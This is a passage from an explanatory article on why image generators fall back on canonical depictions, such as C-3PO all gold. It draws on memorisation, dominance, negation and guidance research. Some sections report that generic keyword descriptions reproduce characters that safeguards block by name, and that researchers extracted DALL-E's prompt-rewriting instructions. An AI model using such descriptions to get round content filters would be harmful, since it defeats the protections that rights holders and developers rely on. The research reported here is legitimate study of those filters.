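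Most of the copied pictures had at least 100 near-duplicates in the training data, partly because the team searched only among heavily duplicated pictures. Still, 100 near-duplicates make up less than one in a million of the training pictures. A picture can therefore be a tiny part of the dataset but most of what is paired with a particular caption.

The result also depends on the model. Google's Imagen, which is larger than Stable Diffusion, copied 23 of the 1,000 most duplicated pictures in its training data. It also copied three of the 500 most unusual ones, each of which occurred only once. The same search found no copies in Stable Diffusion, even among 10,000 unusual pictures.

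Somepalli and colleagues had already reported in *Diffusion Art or Digital Forgery?* (2022) that 1.88% of 9,000 images from Stable Diffusion closely resembled a training picture. They consider duplication an incomplete explanation, partly because it matters only when some pictures are repeated more often than others.

Captions seem to be part of the explanation. *Understanding Data Replication in Diffusion Models* (Somepalli et al., 2023) reports that repeating a picture together with its caption contributed to copying, while repeating only the picture had no effect or even reduced it. A plausible reason is that a repeated caption is linked to a single picture, while varied captions link the picture to many prompts.

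Removing near-duplicates from the training data cut suspected copies to a fifth in *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (2024). But in *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models*, Webster (2023) found that newer systems still produced what he calls "template verbatims", even when developers had removed duplicates. These images reproduce a training picture largely intact, but a search has to mask the parts that differ to find the match. *Diffusion Art or Digital Forgery?* has a possible example, in which the phrase "Canvas Wall Art Print" brings back a particular sofa. According to *Filtering Memorization from Parameter-Space in Diffusion Models* (2026), such local memorisation is harder to detect and prevent than whole-picture copying.

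More recent work also looks for causes in how the model processes a prompt. *You Don't Need All That Attention* (2026) builds on the finding that particular "trigger" tokens (words or parts of words) cause the model to reproduce training pictures. *Memorization In Stable Diffusion Is Unexpectedly Driven by CLIP Embeddings* (2026) examines the padding that fills the unused space after a short prompt. In early versions of Stable Diffusion, this padding largely repeats the vector that marks the end of the prompt. All previously reported prompts that lead to copies have fewer than 40 tokens, which leaves room for more than 30 near-duplicates of that vector. Stable Diffusion 2.1 doesn't have these duplicates and makes far fewer exact copies, but it also differs from the earlier versions in other ways.

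If a particular gold droid is a copy, removing duplicates or changing the padding might get rid of it, but the next droid would probably still be gold.

### Many pictures of one look

When Nasr and colleagues asked Stable Diffusion for "A Photograph of Barack Obama", they got a recognisable image of him that wasn't close to any training picture. The model had learned a prototype of Obama from many different photographs.

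*Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize* (Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues, 2025) helps explain how a model can learn a general appearance without copying. The researchers trained small diffusion models on sets of 128 to 32,768 greyscale face photos, each 32 pixels wide. During training, they tracked how good the generated images were and how many were copies.

Good images appeared after about 100,000 training steps, however many photos the set contained. Copies of the photos appeared later, after roughly 300 steps per photo, or about 300,000 steps for a set of 1,000 and 3 million for a set of 10,000. Until then, the model had a smooth estimate of what the faces were like as a group, with little trace of individual photos. A larger set delayed copying even when the model saw every photo equally often, so the delay wasn't just due to less repetition. Models with more parameters started making good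 images and copying photos sooner.

In the experiments by Bonnaire and colleagues, the model learns the general pattern first and starts copying only if training goes on long enough. This makes it less likely that a cure for copying would also cure defaults, although the earlier extraction studies could suggest that repeated pictures become defaults because the model stores them.

The droid would also almost always be gold in both phases. A model that fitted its training data perfectly would only reproduce its training pictures, and 99% of those in the invented example are gold. A model whose training stopped earlier would draw new droids, and if its smooth estimate preserved the proportions, 99% of them would be gold too. Applying the face results to droids is an inference, because the face models had no captions and nobody counted how often they drew rare features.

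The most direct evidence on how training pictures produce a strong prototype comes from *Dominant vs. Dominated* (Jeong and Lee, 2025). Jeong and Lee noticed that the prompt "Neuschwanstein Castle coaster" produced the famous Bavarian castle but rarely a coaster. Photos of the castle look much alike, while coasters come in many shapes, colours and materials. They suspected that the lack of variety in the castle photos caused the coaster to be left out.

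They tested the idea by teaching Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.1 new names such as "sks castle", where "sks" is a string with no useful meaning. For each name they prepared five training sets, all with 120 pictures of one landmark, that ranged from nearly identical to fairly varied. They then prompted the models for the landmark together with something else, such as a castle with a fountain nearby. An AI model answered five yes-or-no questions about whether each of the two things was in the picture. The dominance score was

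$$\frac{C_1 \times (N - C_2)}{N^2} \times 100,$$

where $C_1$ and $C_2$ are the numbers of "yes" answers for the landmark and its companion, and $N$ is 5. A score of 100 means that the castle is clearly there and the fountain is missing.

Scores tended to be higher when the training pictures were more alike. The trend was statistically significant in five of the six combinations of landmark and model, and it also appeared with Van Gogh's style and with the Minions from the *Despicable Me* films. The size of the effect varied a lot. For one landmark, the difference between the most uniform and the most varied set was about 30 points on Stable Diffusion 1.4 but only 7 on version 2.1.

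Since every set contained 120 pictures, the number of pictures can't explain the difference. C-3PO's default may be strong because his pictures look alike, not just because there are so many. A character with a million pictures in a hundred different costumes might well have a weaker default than an obscure character who always wears the same coat.

The experiment tested whether a second subject appeared in the picture, so it is only indirect evidence about the blue arm, which is a change to a feature of a single subject. Characters may also be less uniform than landmarks. Jeong and Lee measured the distance between training pictures of the same subject, where 0 means that the measuring model detects no difference between two pictures. The median was 0.31 for landmarks, 0.44 for characters and 0.47 for everyday objects, which puts characters much closer to objects. C-3PO was not among the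 23 characters, though, and his pictures may vary less because he changes clothes less often than a character like Barbie.

Jeong and Lee also found signs that dominance and copying work differently inside the model. They switched off attention heads one at a time. These are small components that connect parts of the picture with words in the prompt. Switching off a single head stopped the copying for 388 of 500 prompts known to produce copies, but it fixed only 136 of 300 dominance prompts on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 36 of 300 on version 2.1. The two tests had different criteria for success, so the rates aren't strictly comparable, but copying seems to depend on a few components and dominance on many.

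### When there are too few pictures

A rare subject has the opposite problem, as the model may hardly learn what it looks like. Udandarao and colleagues compared how often concepts occurred in training data with how well 34 models handled them, including 10 that match images with text and 24 that generate images. They used automated scores and human ratings to judge how attractive the generated images were and how well they matched the prompt.

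Performance improved by about the same amount each time the number of matching training pictures grew tenfold. Going from 100 pictures to 1,000 therefore helps about as much as going from 10 to 100, although it takes ten times as many new pictures. The pattern held for the text-matching models even after the team removed the 50 million training pictures most similar to the test images. The team didn't repeat this check on the image generators, so other differences between common and rare subjects could explain part of the result for those models.

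The team also collected 290 of the rarest concepts, including eggnog, the wormsnake and the tropical kingbird, and tried them on three image generators, which often drew the wrong thing or something unrecognisable. Getting the wrong snake is a different problem from getting a gold droid, because the model has no well-learned picture of the wormsnake to fall back on.

Both problems can affect the same prompt. C-3PO's name is probably common enough for a model to learn him well, but ten pictures of him with a red arm may leave that version about as poorly learned as the wormsnake. The red arm is then hard to generate, because the default is strong and the model has learned very little about the alternative. This extends Udandarao and colleagues' finding, since they counted subjects and not versions of one subject.

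### What nobody can check in commercial models

All of these explanations start from the training data, which outsiders can't inspect for most commercial image generators. Nasr and colleagues couldn't show Imagen's copies next to the originals because Google hasn't published the training set.

There is some reason to expect closed datasets to resemble open ones. When Udandarao and colleagues compared four open datasets, they found correlations of 0.63 to 0.97 in how often concepts occurred, even though the datasets' creators had collected and filtered them differently. Companies that collect pictures from the web probably end up with similar proportions too, unless they deliberately change them. But these correlations measure how often subjects such as hats occur, not how those subjects are depicted, such as how many of the droids are gold.

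Researchers have measured how duplicates affect copying, how uniform pictures affect dominance and how frequency affects quality, mostly in Stable Diffusion and other open models that are now several years old. It is an inference that a rare version's share of the training data sets its share of the output, that captions omitting the distinguishing detail make that version harder to request, and that any of this explains a particular default in a current commercial model, such as watches showing 10:10. Researchers have compared training data with output for gender and occupation, but apparently not for clock hands or droid arms. With an open dataset, they could fairly easily count how many captioned watch photos show 10:10, then how many watches show it in pictures from a model trained on that dataset.

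## Why do famous characters such as C-3PO appear even when the prompt does not name them?

An image generator can draw a famous character that the prompt doesn't name, because it can associate a few ordinary words with the same pictures as the name. If most training captions that combine "golden", "humanoid" and "robot" describe pictures of C-3PO, a user who wants an original golden robot may well get him instead. He will probably look the way most pictures show him, which differs slightly from how he looks in the films.

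### C-3PO's silver leg

ScreenCrush found that the lower part of C-3PO's right leg is silver in all three films of the original *Star Wars* trilogy, starting with his first appearance. Anthony Daniels, who plays him, has said the costume had the silver leg from the beginning, to suggest that the droid had a history before the story starts.

Many fans never notice C-3PO's silver leg. The ScreenCrush writer missed it for nearly 40 years, and according to Daniels, even the photographer on set took weeks to notice. The films mostly show C-3PO from the waist up, R2-D2 often stands in front of his legs, and the silver reflects whatever is near it, including the gold leg and the desert sand. Kenner's toys, which some children spent far more time with than the films, had two gold legs.

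Prasad and Bainbridge (2022), in *The Visual Mandela Effect as Evidence for Shared and Specific False Memories*, tested whether people make the same mistakes about well-known images. They showed 100 adults three versions of each of 40 characters and logos, one correct and two altered, and asked them to pick the correct one. For seven of the 40, including C-3PO, people tended to pick the same wrong version.

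Clearer Thinking's *Report #8* describes a repeat of this experiment with 389 people, which confirmed all seven results. It also notes that the original analysis used the wrong statistical test. With the right test, the original result for Waldo, from *Where's Waldo?*, was no longer significant, but C-3PO's still was. C-3PO's error was the most lopsided of all. The test statistics imply that 73 of the original 100 people chose the wrong version and 18 the correct one. In the repeat, 274 of 389 chose the same wrong version and 85 the correct one.

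In another experiment, 60 people inspected the correct images through a small window that they moved with a mouse. Many still chose the false version afterward, although they had looked at the same parts of the image as the people who chose correctly. When 50 people drew the images from memory, C-3PO was among the images with the most errors of this kind (Hackaday, 2022).

Prasad and Bainbridge also collected the top 100 Google images for each of the seven to check whether people might have seen many wrong pictures. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Visual Memory Distortions Paint a Picture of the Past That Never Was*, 51% of the C-3PO pictures didn't show his legs and 24% showed two gold ones, which leaves about 25% with the silver leg. Exposure to wrong pictures could therefore explain part of the error for C-3PO, but it can't be the general explanation, because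 none of the Monopoly Man pictures had the monocle that people remember.

The researchers concluded that different images probably cause false memories for different reasons. In The Conversation, they suggested that people rarely see C-3PO's legs and fill the gap with their knowledge that bodies are usually one colour.

The study shows that a canonical depiction can differ from the subject's true appearance. About three quarters of the Google pictures contain no silver leg, so an all-gold C-3PO can be typical but wrong. The study was about human memory and involved no image generators, so it doesn't show that people and models get the leg wrong for the same reason. It would help to give people who judge generated pictures of C-3PO a film still to compare, because most would probably accept two gold legs.

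The Google pictures also complicate the idea that image generators draw C-3PO all gold simply because nearly all pictures show him that way. About half of the pictures that show his legs include the silver one. If training pictures have similar proportions, a model that reproduces them faithfully should draw a silver leg in roughly half of its full-length pictures. If a model almost never drew one, there would have to be another reason, such as guidance, or silver that is too hard to see in the training pictures. But 100 search results are only a rough guide to any model's training pictures.

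### Characters nobody asked for

*Generative AI Has a Visual Plagiarism Problem* (Marcus and Southen, *IEEE Spectrum*, January 2024) showed that image generators can draw film characters from generic descriptions. Southen had found that an early version of Midjourney v6 produced near-copies of film scenes when he named the film. When he and Marcus then tried prompts that named neither a film nor a character, Midjourney still produced recognisable characters, including the Mandalorian, Darth Vader and Luke Skywalker from *Star Wars*.

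They don't name C-3PO among these results. He appears elsewhere in the article, in an example from an X user whose DALL-E 3 prompt first produced pictures of him and later only a refusal.

Even a single generic word led Midjourney to produce images that closely resembled film frames, and a two-word request for toys led DALL-E 3 to produce a range of familiar characters. The near-identical frames look like memorisation, while a recognisable Darth Vader in a new pose more likely reflects a prototype of the character.

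Marcus and Southen found hundreds of recognisable characters in two weeks. They didn't report how many prompts failed to produce one, so their article shows that these characters can appear but not how often. Other people got similar results within days, and Marcus notes that Avram Piltch of Tom's Hardware broadly replicated them.

### Five words can nearly replace a description

He, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Fantastic Copyrighted Beasts and How (Not) to Generate Them*, measured how often characters appear without their names. They chose 50 popular characters from films, animation and video games, including Batman, Elsa, Pikachu and Mario, and ran most of their tests on an open model called Playground v2.5. They scored the pictures in two ways:

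$$\mathrm{DETECT}=\sum_{C\in\mathcal{D}} d(C, I_C), \qquad \mathrm{CONS}=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{C\in\mathcal{D}} c\big(s(C), I_C\big).$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the list of 50 characters and $I_C$ is the picture generated for character $C$. The value of $d$ is 1 if GPT-4V, an AI model that can interpret images, recognises the character in the picture, and 0 if not. DETECT is therefore the number of characters that appeared. CONS measures whether the pictures still broadly match what the user wanted. For each character, $s(C)$ is a general description, such as "cartoon mouse" for Mickey Mouse, and $c$ is the probability that another model answers "yes" when asked whether the picture fits that description.

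When the prompt was the character's name, about 30 of the 50 characters appeared. When it was a description of about 60 words that left out the name, 24 appeared. Five keywords produced almost as many characters as the long description, and 20 keywords produced more. The words "videogame" and "plumber" were enough to produce Mario.

By contrast, even a slightly misspelled name generally didn't produce the character, so a few correctly spelled ordinary words can be more likely to produce it than the misspelled name.

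GPT-4V's judgments were 82.5% accurate, so small differences between these counts mean little. The models are also several years old. Some of the descriptions produced characters in DALL-E 3, which blocked requests that named them, but the main figures don't come from such commercial systems.

### Why a description can act as a name

Suppose 20,000 captions in the training data contain "plumber", and 100 of them belong to pictures of Mario. Another word, "videogame", appears in 50,000 captions, of which 1,000 belong to Mario. Either word alone rarely means Mario. But if only 100 captions contain both words and 90 of those belong to Mario, then together they identify him 90% of the time. (All these numbers are invented.)

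A model trained on these captions would learn to draw Mario for "videogame plumber" the same way it learns to draw C-3PO in gold. The phrase describes a whole category to the user, but in the training data it nearly always appears with pictures of Mario.

The way He and colleagues chose keywords supports this explanation. GPT-4 suggested words that describe each character, and the team ranked them in several ways. Ranking them by how often they appeared with the character's name in the captions of LAION-2B, another open LAION collection, generally worked best. Counts from text-only collections were usually less effective. This isn't proof, because the team didn't train a model on captions without these combinations to see whether the characters disappeared.

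The text encoder also seems to contribute. The team generated 100 descriptions of each character and ranked them by how similar the encoder's numerical representation of each was to that of the character's name. The closest descriptions produced 24 characters, and even the most distant produced 16, nearly a third of those tested.

Someone who wants an original robot may add details to make it more distinctive, but every detail that fits C-3PO makes him more likely to appear. Leaving out his name may not help, because a prompt that still describes him could produce both the droid and his gold arms.

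### How well developers can keep a character out

Companies have a legal reason to prevent pictures of famous characters. To do this, DALL-E 3 used a language model to rewrite prompts, replacing a name such as "Mario" with a more general description. Luxi He and colleagues simulated this by giving GPT-4 the rewriting instructions that researchers had extracted from DALL-E.

They also tested negative prompts, which list what the picture should not contain. The generator applies them through guidance, pushing the picture away from the listed words at each step. These are the average numbers of characters that appeared in Playground v2.5, out of 50:

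| Negative prompt | With the character's name as the prompt | With the rewritten prompt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.3 | 14.3 |
| Character's name | 23.7 | 7.7 |
| Name and ten associated keywords | 20.7 | 4.3 |

Rewriting the prompt alone roughly halved the number of characters that appeared. It didn't do better partly because a rewritten prompt can drop the name but keep the description. The rewritten version of "Mario" still described a man of Italian descent from the world of classic video games, with a bushy moustache, a red cap and blue overalls. Across all characters, the rewritten prompts that still produced the character contained more of its top five keywords than those that didn't, on average 0.67 against 0.39.

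Negative prompts alone lowered the count even less, but the combination reduced it to about four. On three other open image models, the combination cut the count from between 25 and 34 to between 2 and 5. A video model still produced 11 characters.

The pictures remained about as close to what the user wanted as before, with a CONS score of 0.81 compared with 0.75 for the unprotected model. However, CONS only measures general traits, so a different cartoon mouse can score as well as Mickey. That works for a company that wants to avoid a famous character, but it would be useless to someone who wants C-3PO with a blue arm. They need to keep the character and change one feature, and a negative prompt containing "C-3PO" steers the image away from the whole droid.

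The system also has to work out which character the user's words point to before it can put the right name in the negative prompt. For their main tests, He and colleagues assumed that it could.

### The Gruffalo and the Midjourney lawsuit

Newer systems still differ in how readily they draw protected characters. In November 2026, TechRadar's *The Gruffalo's illustrator is 'seriously considering' suing AI companies* reported an informal test with the Gruffalo, the monster from a children's book that Axel Scheffler illustrated. ChatGPT refused a direct request but drew a slimmer, friendlier creature that was not quite the Gruffalo when given a detailed description. Gemini drew a nearly indistinguishable Gruffalo and added the Mouse, another character from the book.

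The article says only that Gemini received "the exact same starting prompt as before", which could mean either the description or the original request. The description didn't mention the Mouse, so if Gemini received that, his appearance would be good evidence that a description can have the same effect as a name. The Mouse is much less surprising if Gemini received the original request and it named the Gruffalo. Later prompts did name the Gruffalo, and Gemini drew the book's cover and the Gruffalo in lederhosen. ChatGPT's looser version is also hard to interpret, since a safeguard may have changed the prompt or the model may have followed the description less closely.

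Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. are suing Midjourney for copyright infringement in a California court over similar pictures. *Midjourney Seeks To Narrow Disney AI Copyright Claims* (Lidgett, 2026) reported in July that the company had asked the court to narrow some of the claims. On 23 November, the judge indicated he was inclined to let the studios argue that Midjourney encouraged users to make infringing images, according to *Midjourney Fights Uphill To Trim Studios' AI Infringement Suit* (Clough, 2026). This is an early view of a legal argument and doesn't establish how often Midjourney draws characters that the prompt doesn't name. *Magistrate judge approves a protocol under which Midjourney must copy all image* (PayAuthors, 2026) describes a September order that requires Midjourney to copy the training data for versions 4 to 8 of its models into storage controlled by the studios'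 lawyers. The studios may then be able to count how often their characters appear in the data, which would be useful evidence, although the results might never become public.

### A simple test for the blue arm

There seems to be no published controlled test of whether image generators can change one feature of C-3PO. Such a test wouldn't need much more than a list of prompts, each asking for a full-length picture:

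| The prompt asks for | What the result would show |
|---|---|
| C-3PO | The model's default |
| C-3PO with a gold left arm | How well it follows a request for the default |
| C-3PO with a red left arm | Whether it can draw a look similar to one from a film |
| C-3PO with a blue left arm | Whether it can draw a look that few or no pictures show |
| An unfamiliar grey robot with a red or blue left arm | Whether it can colour a single arm at all |

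With 100 pictures for each prompt, the margin of error would be at most about 10 percentage points. The people judging the pictures shouldn't know the prompts. They should record the colour of each arm separately, because a picture with the wrong arm painted blue differs from the default but still mixes up left and right. Refusals should be counted separately. It would be best to start with an open model without prompt rewriting, since a commercial system might remove "C-3PO" from the prompt before the generator receives it.

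If the model usually gives the unfamiliar grey robot a blue arm but rarely gives C-3PO one, it can draw a blue arm, and something about C-3PO is preventing it. If the model gives C-3PO a red arm more reliably than a blue one, but red has no such advantage on the grey robot, the pictures of C-3PO with a red arm have probably helped. Researchers could then replace his name with a description of a golden humanoid robot and ask for the blue arm again. If the model still draws C-3PO with two gold arms, the description is enough to produce both the character and his default appearance.

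## Why does a written instruction lose to the default?

A written instruction can fail because the default is very strong, because the model barely connects the words with the requested feature, or for both reasons. If a user asks for C-3PO with a silver lower leg, the result depends on how probable a silver leg is given the name "C-3PO", and on how much the words "silver leg" raise that probability. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, combines the two.

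### The odds of a silver leg

Suppose C-3PO's lower leg can only be silver or gold. Then

$$\frac{P(\text{silver}\mid\text{name, instruction})}{P(\text{gold}\mid\text{name, instruction})}=\frac{P(\text{silver}\mid\text{name})}{P(\text{gold}\mid\text{name})}\times\frac{P(\text{instruction}\mid\text{silver, name})}{P(\text{instruction}\mid\text{gold, name})}.$$

The first fraction on the right is the prior odds. The second is the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more often the instruction's words accompany pictures of C-3PO with a silver leg than pictures of him with a gold one.

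Suppose one in 100 pictures of C-3PO shows a silver leg, and the words "silver leg" appear in the captions of 50 in every 1,000 pictures that show one and one in every 1,000 that don't. (These numbers are invented, and the Google results suggest that the silver leg is more common.) The prior odds are 1 to 99 and the likelihood ratio is 50, so the odds become 50 to 99. The instruction therefore raises the chance of a silver leg from 1% to about 34%, and about two in three pictures still show a gold leg.

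If the model hardly distinguishes "C-3PO with a silver leg" from "C-3PO", the ratio might be only 1.2. The chance of a silver leg would then rise from 1% to 1.2%, and the user would probably conclude that the model had ignored the instruction.

This calculation helps explain why the strength of a default predicted so little in the clock study, although image generators don't carry it out. A written time seems to have a very large likelihood ratio for Seedream 5 Pro, enough to overcome a strong prior, and a small one for Ideogram 4.5.

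### What guidance does to the odds

Guidance can make up for a weak instruction, at least on paper. It combines the model's estimates of the noise with and without the prompt (developers hide some captions during training so that the model learns to make both):

$$\hat{\varepsilon}=f_\theta(x_t,t,\varnothing)+w\,\big[f_\theta(x_t,t,c)-f_\theta(x_t,t,\varnothing)\big].$$

Here $f_\theta$ is the model's estimate of the noise in the unfinished picture $x_t$, $c$ is the prompt, $\varnothing$ is an empty prompt and $w$ is the strength of the guidance. At $w=1$ the system uses the ordinary estimate for the prompt, and higher values exaggerate the difference the prompt makes. Developers accept this distortion because it makes the pictures look much better. In an example from *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), setting $w$ to 1.5 cut a standard measure of the gap between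 generated and real images from 9.62 to 2.27.

For a picture $x$, Bayes' rule turns the earlier idealised formula for guidance into

$$p_w(x\mid c)\;\propto\;p(x)\,p(c\mid x)^{w},$$

which raises the likelihood ratio to the power $w$. *Probability-Flow Distillation* (2026) describes guidance in similar terms, as a reweighting by a likelihood ratio.

Suppose first that guidance affects only the instruction, as it would if the system used "C-3PO" instead of an empty prompt for the comparison. With $w=2$, a ratio of 50 becomes 2,500, and the chance of a silver leg rises from 34% to 96%. But even with $w=7.5$, a ratio of 1.2 grows to only about 3.9, which gives a chance of about 4%. Guidance amplifies the connection the model already makes between the words and the feature, so it does little when that connection is weak.

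Normally the comparison is with an empty prompt, so guidance also strengthens the character's name. If silver and gold legs were equally common across all pictures, the preference for gold would come entirely from the name, and guidance would amplify that preference too:

| Likelihood ratio of the instruction | $w$ | Chance of silver if guidance strengthens only the instruction | Chance of silver if it also strengthens the name |
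|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 34% | 34% |
| 50 | 2 | 96% | 20% |
| 200 | 1 | 67% | 67% |
| 200 | 2 | 99.8% | 80% |
| 1.2 | 7.5 | 4% | almost 0% |

With a ratio of 50, more guidance now makes the silver leg less likely, because the name favours gold by 99 to 1. A user who turns up the guidance to get a silver leg may therefore get an all-gold droid more often. With a ratio of 200, the instruction outweighs the name, and more guidance helps. The true effect probably lies between the last two columns, since some of the preference for gold may not come from the name.

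Real samplers, the procedures that turn noise into a picture, don't follow the ideal formula exactly. Bradley and Nakkiran (2024) prove this in *Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector*, using simple bell curves in place of pictures. In one of their examples, the ideal formula with $w=7.5$ gives a distribution with a variance of 0.24, while two common samplers give 0.14 and 0.01, so both produce less variety than the formula predicts. This happens because guidance combines two noisy distributions at every step, which isn't the same as combining the clean ones and then adding noise. The percentages in the table therefore show the direction of the effect, but not its size in a particular system.

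Guidance can also strengthen a default that the prompt doesn't mention. *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance* (Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) shows mathematically that, in a simplified model, strong guidance concentrates pictures around a single prototypical one, which is the picture the system would make from a starting point with no noise.

They tested the prediction on FLUX-Klein-9B with prompts that produced two versions about equally often without extra guidance, such as a subject facing left or right. They generated pictures from 512 starting points for each prompt. As guidance increased, the version that matched the prototypical picture became more common but never completely replaced the other, which also fits their theory. None of these prompts asked for the rarer version, so the experiment doesn't show how guidance affects an instruction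 that contradicts the default.

### Blue in the wrong place

The likelihood ratio for a blue arm can be low even if the model has learned what "blue" looks like. The word may make blue more likely somewhere in the picture, such as on the wall behind the droid, without making a blue arm much more likely. Researchers use the term "attribute binding" for connecting each attribute with the right object. The green that spread across Davis's bicycle is another binding failure.

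Colouring one object is fairly easy for recent models. *NegT2IBench* (Elfatairy, Bravo and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven open models, counting Stable Diffusion 1.5 twice because it ran with two different text encoders. The test used 4,800 prompts, each with one to four statements about colour, material, size or position, and four pictures were made for each prompt. Software detected the objects and checked each statement separately. When the prompt made a single positive statement about colour, such as "a red cup", 85% of pictures were right.

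Accuracy dropped quickly with extra statements. FLUX.2-dev did best on single positive statements of all kinds, with 76% of its pictures right. With two, it got 50% right, compared with the about 58% expected if it handled each statement independently and as well as it handled one. Putting attributes on the wrong object could explain some of the difference, but prompts about position or size also name an extra object for each extra statement, and the model may have left one out. With two positive and two negated statements, no model got more than 8.4% of its pictures right.

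### Left, behind and near

"C-3PO with a blue left arm and a gold right arm" contains the same words as "C-3PO with a gold left arm and a blue right arm". If the text encoder doesn't preserve word order, the image component receives nearly the same numbers for both prompts and can't reliably draw the one requested. The same applies to "a horse behind a computer mouse" and "a computer mouse behind a horse".

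Models do have trouble with relations like these. In the tests by Elfatairy and colleagues, pictures were right 46% of the time when the prompt asked for two objects near each other or far apart, and 42% when it asked for one in front of or behind the other. Some depth failures may come from the scoring, because a picture failed if the software couldn't tell which object was in front. Both rates are still far below the 85% for colour. A strong default probably doesn't explain this, since there is no canonical picture of a backpack and a parking meter.

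These results don't show whether the text encoder lost the relation or the image component couldn't draw it. Comparing prompts that use the same words in a different order would help, because indistinguishable sets of pictures would mean the order made no difference. Giving the model a drawing can also help separate the two explanations, as it did for the clock models that could set the hands from a diagram but not from words.

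### No elephants

Language Log's *Another elephant in the room* (March 2025) reposted a Reddit user's attempt to get a photo of an empty room with "absolutely NO elephants" from ChatGPT. The room had elephants in it. A commenter tried the same prompt in Microsoft's Copilot and got a room with a tiny elephant in the middle. After a complaint, Copilot apologised and produced a bigger elephant. Another commenter objected four times and eventually got an empty room with an elephant visible through the window.

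A third commenter offered the plausible explanation that captions containing the word "elephant" usually belong to pictures with elephants, because people rarely mention elephants when captioning a picture of an empty room. Asking for "no elephants" could therefore make an elephant more likely, unless the model has learned that "no" reverses the meaning. This failure differs from the gold droid because empty rooms don't contain elephants by default, so the instruction itself probably put the elephant there.

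The benchmark by Elfatairy and colleagues tests negated attributes and relations. A prompt for "a non-red cup" still requires a cup, so a model can't pass by leaving out the cup. Accuracy for colour fell from 85% with a positive statement to 31% with a negated one. Across all prompts, for 41.5% of the failed statements, the picture showed exactly what the prompt had ruled out.

A low score after negation may mean that naming red, even in "non-red", made the model more likely to draw it. Cups come in many colours, so a model that ignored the word would probably have drawn fewer red ones. But the benchmark tends to use colours that are plausible for each object, and it has no prompts that leave the colour out, so nobody knows how often these models would have drawn red anyway.

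High scores can mislead too. Janus-Pro-7B scored highest on single negated statements, at 55%, but it also scored only 55% on single positive ones. A model that often fails to apply a requested attribute will sometimes avoid a forbidden one by accident.

In *T2I Models Rarely Invert Negation but Often Fail to Suppress Negated Concepts*, Gautam, Bharati and colleagues (2026) compared pictures generated from pairs of prompts, one asking for a thing or property and the other ruling it out. Human raters judged 300 pairs for each of two open models, FLUX.2 and Qwen-Image-2512. The excluded thing or property was still visible in 87% of the pictures from negated prompts. It appeared with the negated prompt but not the positive one in only three of the 600 pairs.

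That result is consistent with the commenter's explanation for the elephant. The paper compares "no streetlights" with a prompt that asks for streetlights, and it would be strange if the negated prompt produced more of them. Testing whether "no elephants" adds elephants requires comparing it with a prompt that doesn't mention them.

Commercial models did better but did not solve the problem. Gautam and colleagues scored models on a scale where 1 means the feature always appears when requested and never appears when negated. On identical prompts, OpenAI's GPT-Image-1.5 scored 0.09 and the open models averaged 0.03. The scores come from automatic judges that agreed poorly with people about individual pictures, so they are more useful for comparing models than for estimating how often negation works.

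Wording also mattered. The open models did worst on negated relations such as "not on the table". They handled "dirty" better than a phrase such as "no streetlights", perhaps because "dirty" names a familiar appearance the models can draw. By the same reasoning, "C-3PO with a blue left arm" should work better than "C-3PO whose left arm is not gold", which adds the word "gold" to a prompt that already tends to produce it.

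### Is the text encoder to blame?

If the encoder produces nearly the same numbers for "red" and "not red", the image component can't be expected to tell them apart. Two experiments that changed the encoding had very different results.

*SpaceVLM* (2025) removes the unwanted concept from the numbers that represent the prompt. On 107 negated prompts, this raised the accuracy of the image generator GALIP by up to 37% over the methods it was compared with, as scored by an AI judge. Elfatairy and colleagues gave Stable Diffusion 1.5 an encoder trained to handle negation, but its overall accuracy rose only from 14.5% to 14.9%. The two Stable Diffusion runs also used different guidance settings, so even this small gain may not come from the encoder.

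The different architectures could explain the contrast. GALIP receives a single list of numbers for the whole prompt, so removing "elephant" from the list removes much of what could produce one. Stable Diffusion receives separate numbers for each token, and its image component may still respond to those for "red" even if those for "not" have improved. The image component also learned to draw from the original encoder's numbers, so better ones help only if it can use the difference. The two experiments also used different prompts and judges. Together, they suggest that the encoder is part of the problem in some systems but that replacing it isn't a general solution.

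### Drawing a world with different laws

*Are Text-to-Image Models Inductivist Turkeys?* tests instructions that contradict much more than the colour of an arm. Its benchmark, CF-World, published in June 2026, contains 1,092 scenarios from physics, biology, chemistry, geography and sociology. Each has prompts at three levels:

- **Factual.** The prompt describes a scene under ordinary laws, such as a person wading in a swimming pool.
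- **Explicit counterfactual.** The prompt changes a law and describes the visible result. If the surface tension of water is infinitely strong, the person walks on top of the pool.
- **Implicit counterfactual.** The prompt gives only the changed law, and the model has to work out what the scene would look like.

The AI model Gemini-3-Pro wrote the scenarios, and five of the paper's authors reviewed 3,000 of them and kept just over a third. Gemini-3-Pro and Qwen3-VL-235B then scored pictures from 14 image generators between 0 and 1. Most of the score depends on whether the picture shows the required result, and the rest on whether the scene is consistent and the image is technically sound.

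These are the results, with the commercial models in the last four rows:

| Model | Qwen: factual | Qwen: explicit | Qwen: implicit | Gemini: factual | Gemini: explicit | Gemini: implicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SANA 1.5 | 0.82 | 0.35 | 0.23 | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.17 |
| Janus-Pro-7B | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.11 |
| Show-o2 | 0.76 | 0.31 | 0.19 | 0.66 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Z-image | 0.82 | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.75 | 0.34 | 0.16 |
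| Lumina-DiMOO | 0.74 | 0.31 | 0.19 | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.16 |
| BAGEL | 0.80 | 0.29 | 0.16 | 0.73 | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| BAGEL-CoT | 0.88 | 0.44 | 0.30 | 0.82 | 0.42 | 0.26 |
| OmniGen2 | 0.76 | 0.31 | 0.19 | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| FLUX.2-dev | 0.81 | 0.42 | 0.26 | 0.83 | 0.48 | 0.29 |
| Qwen-Image | 0.83 | 0.35 | 0.24 | 0.80 | 0.38 | 0.23 |
| Nano Banana | 0.93 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.88 | 0.65 | 0.52 |
| Nano Banana Pro | 0.95 | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
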